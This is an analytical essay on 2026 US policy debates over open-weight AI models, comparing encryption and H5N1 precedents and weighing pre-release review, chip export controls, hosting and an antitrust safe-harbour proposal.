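Talk of sanctions after the launch of Kimi K3 led much of the American industry to defend open models. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia published an open letter opposing a ban on open models. Lawfare counts more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, says that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had attracted attention. Anthropic did not sign.

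The signatories argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They think relying on a few closed models is dangerous because those models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They want the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They would use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

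Most of the companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and many other signatories build products on them, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI's position was less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as both favouring more scrutiny of open models. OpenAI could hold that view and still sign, because the letter opposes a ban but does not rule out testing.

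### Encryption controls as a precedent

EFF and the R Street Institute both compare AI models with encryption software. The letter's signatories compare open weights with open-source software more generally, which runs much of the internet. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. Restrictions on encryption failed to contain it and harmed the public.

EFF says the export controls kept developers from sharing improvements in computer security. The weak export keys that left websites vulnerable in 2015 are good evidence of harm. But the controls partly worked, because they delayed strong encryption in ordinary commercial products. Restrictions on model weights might likewise work better against large companies than against volunteers or criminals.

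2. Model weights resemble encryption software in the ways that matter.

Anyone can copy source code or model weights, nobody can recall them, and defenders need both. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) object in *Open-Access AI* that weights are much less open than source code. A programmer can use source code to find the cause of a fault or build a new program, but weights do not reveal the data that produced them. Nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data.

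Supporters can reply that users have adapted open models in enormous numbers without the training data. This supports their claims about competition and choice. It is weaker evidence that openness makes models safer, because outsiders may discover a fault without being able to find its cause.

A stronger objection is that encryption mainly protects people, and model weights may not. The NVIDIA letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that wide access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly but defences would take years to deploy. Programmers can often repair software within weeks, so the letter's argument is stronger for hacking than for biology.

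3. Restrictions on weights will therefore fail and do harm as well.

Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026. Within weeks, according to the R Street Institute, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same programs by using older open models together. Their test was easier, because Mythos's results had already shown which programs were worth searching. Still, this is evidence that limiting access to one model does not contain an ability for long.

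R Street also thinks the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June helped Chinese developers. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner predicts that countries wanting control over their own AI would turn to Chinese models if the US government restricted American ones. But R Street notes that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its best models too. If it does, Chinese models will be a less reliable alternative.

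Just Security accepts that export controls may gain some time, but doubts they can succeed when people worldwide are developing and adapting models. A few months would be enough to fix some software. The encryption precedent is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a short delay in releasing a model that is well ahead of its rivals. Even EFF accepts that the risks may justify limited regulation if the rules are rational and evenhanded.

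### The case for earlier review

The H5N1 dispute is a better precedent for people who want tests before release, such as MacCarthy, Amodei and Özcan and colleagues. Their position does not depend on it, but the history supports this argument:

1. The H5N1 review came after the results existed, when it was too late to contain them.

Too many people had heard or read the results by the time the NSABB met. An earlier review could have changed the experiments. But the board also had no way to share the details with only selected readers, and an earlier review would not have provided one by itself. Early review can also miss dangerous work. The 2017 framework may have missed some because it let funding agencies decide which proposals to refer.

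2. Releasing weights is as final as publishing a paper.

Both sides accept that developers cannot recall weights once they are released. A release may be even harder to contain than a paper, because someone who downloads a model has the finished product, while a virologist who reads a paper still has to repeat the experiment. But the danger can shrink over time. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix those flaws, even though copies of the model remain.

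AI developers can also release a model in stages, which the flu researchers could not do with their results. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for 11 days before it posted the weights. Thinking Machines would first give selected defenders access through its own servers, then let the public use the model under monitoring. Some customers could also adapt the hosted model to their own data without receiving the weights. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it, so it might never release the weights of a dangerous model.

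3. Review must therefore come before release.

Anthropic wants compulsory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking risks, biological risks and the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions (alignment risk). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei argues for testing whether open models add risk instead of assuming the answer.

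Critics such as David Sacks object that established companies could use such rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios. An exemption for weaker models would protect most small developers, but not one about to catch up with the leaders. The Washington Examiner article opposes any requirement to get federal permission before publishing weights, though it supports transparency about serious security incidents.

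A test must also have consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposal under which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so a staff shortage could turn a compulsory review into a formality. The institute adds that, while there are so few leading laboratories, a government reviewer might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private reviewers.

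The hardest part is covering foreign developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to participate. He thinks China may cooperate against biological weapons because it would be in danger too. MacCarthy hoped that American and Chinese officials would start working together on testing at AI safety talks planned for September 2026.

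### The case for controlling production and hosting

Some people think governments should pay less attention to publication and more to the chips and companies behind a model. Amodei makes the case for controlling chips, which fits Khawam's argument about chokepoints. Their position rests on these claims:

1. Weights are a working machine, whereas an algorithm or a paper explains how to do something.

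This description is fair for a model that can hack on its own, but less so for biology, where the user would still have to do the laboratory work. A weight file is also useless without a computer, so the argument extends to hardware. For the largest models, a government could look for the hardware instead of the file, but this would not work for a model that runs on a laptop.

2. Few organisations can build the strongest models.

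Anthropic argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own chip production is limited. Amodei also wants action against large-scale distillation, which lets developers get more capability from fewer chips. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but not past them.

Better training methods may weaken this advantage. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B on several tests with about a ninth as many weights. It also thought personal computers might one day train highly capable models. Limits on chips may therefore hold back the strongest models for some time, while more developers become able to produce models as good as the previous year's best.

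3. Control therefore belongs at production and hosting.

The US government has already moved in this direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule from November, restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

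Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they may also encourage Chinese developers to publish weights, because companies short of chips need other people to run their models. Amodei's main concern is that authoritarian governments will build powerful AI for their own use, and he says whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger. Chip controls address that danger better than they limit open releases.

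Stout thinks the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to prevent misuse, though they can do so only for the models they host. Masnick objects more fundamentally to Amodei's programme, which he describes as banning everything that makes open models good. That is unfair to the proposed tests, since a harmless model could pass them. It is a more reasonable complaint about the restrictions on chips and distillation, which would make it harder for Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, to train new ones.

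### The safe-harbour proposal

Governments could also reward developers for submitting open models to review. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes doing this through antitrust law. American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate on security threats without violating antitrust law. Under the proposal, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in exchange, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

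The institute wants to give businesses a dependable alternative to Chinese models. It says American open releases are too irregular for customers to plan around, and that the leading laboratories withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Under its proposal, laboratories could work together against distillation while releasing more models.

The proposal would make review a condition of something the laboratories want, much as the NSA could influence Xerox more easily because the company wanted government contracts. Congress would not have to ban anyone from publishing, so the proposal might raise fewer First Amendment problems than a licensing system. But a fixed schedule would pressure the evaluator to approve each model in time. Moonshot has little use for protection from American antitrust law, and an American company that didn't want the safe harbour could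 still publish without a test.

The proposal also depends on Congress granting the protection. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill that would protect legitimate cooperation on AI security. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies have asked for more, including protection for a coordinated slowdown of development. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests that it sees the request as an attempt to shut out competitors. A narrow exemption for sharing information about attacks would have a better chance of passing, but it would give the laboratories less reason to accept a release schedule.

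### What each means of restraint needs

A government that wants to restrict a model's release first needs to see the model while the developer still has the only copy. American officials see some closed models through the voluntary review, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open models might later be reviewed too if they became capable enough. The EU requires developers to notify it of their largest models, which gives officials warning but not necessarily a chance to test the models before release.

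The US government has only partial legal authority to restrict the release of model weights. It can control chips, but its export rules have exempted published weights, and any licensing system for weights would face a First Amendment challenge. American law cannot make a Chinese developer keep its weights private, though China's draft export controls might.

Developers can release a model partially, by hosting it instead of publishing its weights or by filtering its training data. The NSA, CAISI and Britain's AISI have competent reviewers, but outsiders have little reason to trust the American process while its rules are secret.

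The table shows whether model weights meet these needs for each method of restraint, as of early December 2026. "Yes" means that they do, and a dash means that the method does not depend on that need.

| Means | Sight before release | Legal authority | Reach over foreign developers | Workable partial release | Competent, trusted reviewer | Could it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders | No | No | No | – | Partly | Not at all |
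| Voluntary review | Closed models only | – | No | Yes | Partly | In combination |
| Export licences for weights | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | In combination |
| Export licences for chips | – | Yes | Partly | – | – | In combination |
| Hosting with vetted access | Yes | – | No | Yes | Partly | Alone, for a few months |
| Filtering training data | Yes | – | No | Partly | Partly | In combination |
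| Moratoria | No | Partly | No | – | No | In combination |
| Conditions on research funding | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Not at all |
| Gatekeeping by websites and cloud companies | No | Partly | Partly | – | No | In combination |

Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights could work on its own, because a developer can do it without a new law or anyone else's consent. It protects the public only until someone releases a comparable open model or steals the weights. Hosting a model that is no better than existing open ones prevents very little misuse.

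Secrecy orders fail because developers do not need patents, and conditions on research funding fail because the largest developers do not need grants.

The other methods could cover some of each other's gaps. A reviewer could test a model while it was still hosted, and a law could let officials delay the release of its weights if the test revealed a serious marginal risk. Websites and cloud companies could then refuse to carry a model that had failed. Filtering would let the developer publish a safer version, and chip controls might lengthen the time before a rival caught up. A moratorium would help only if developers could check that their rivals had stopped too.

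Even this combination would leave Chinese developers free to publish abroad unless their own government stopped them. If China adopts its draft export controls and applies them to first releases, its officials could require a safety test before granting a licence. But those officials might also approve models that the US government considers dangerous, or refuse harmless ones for commercial reasons. The two governments would need to agree on which abilities were too dangerous to release and trust each other's tests, though their rules could otherwise differ.
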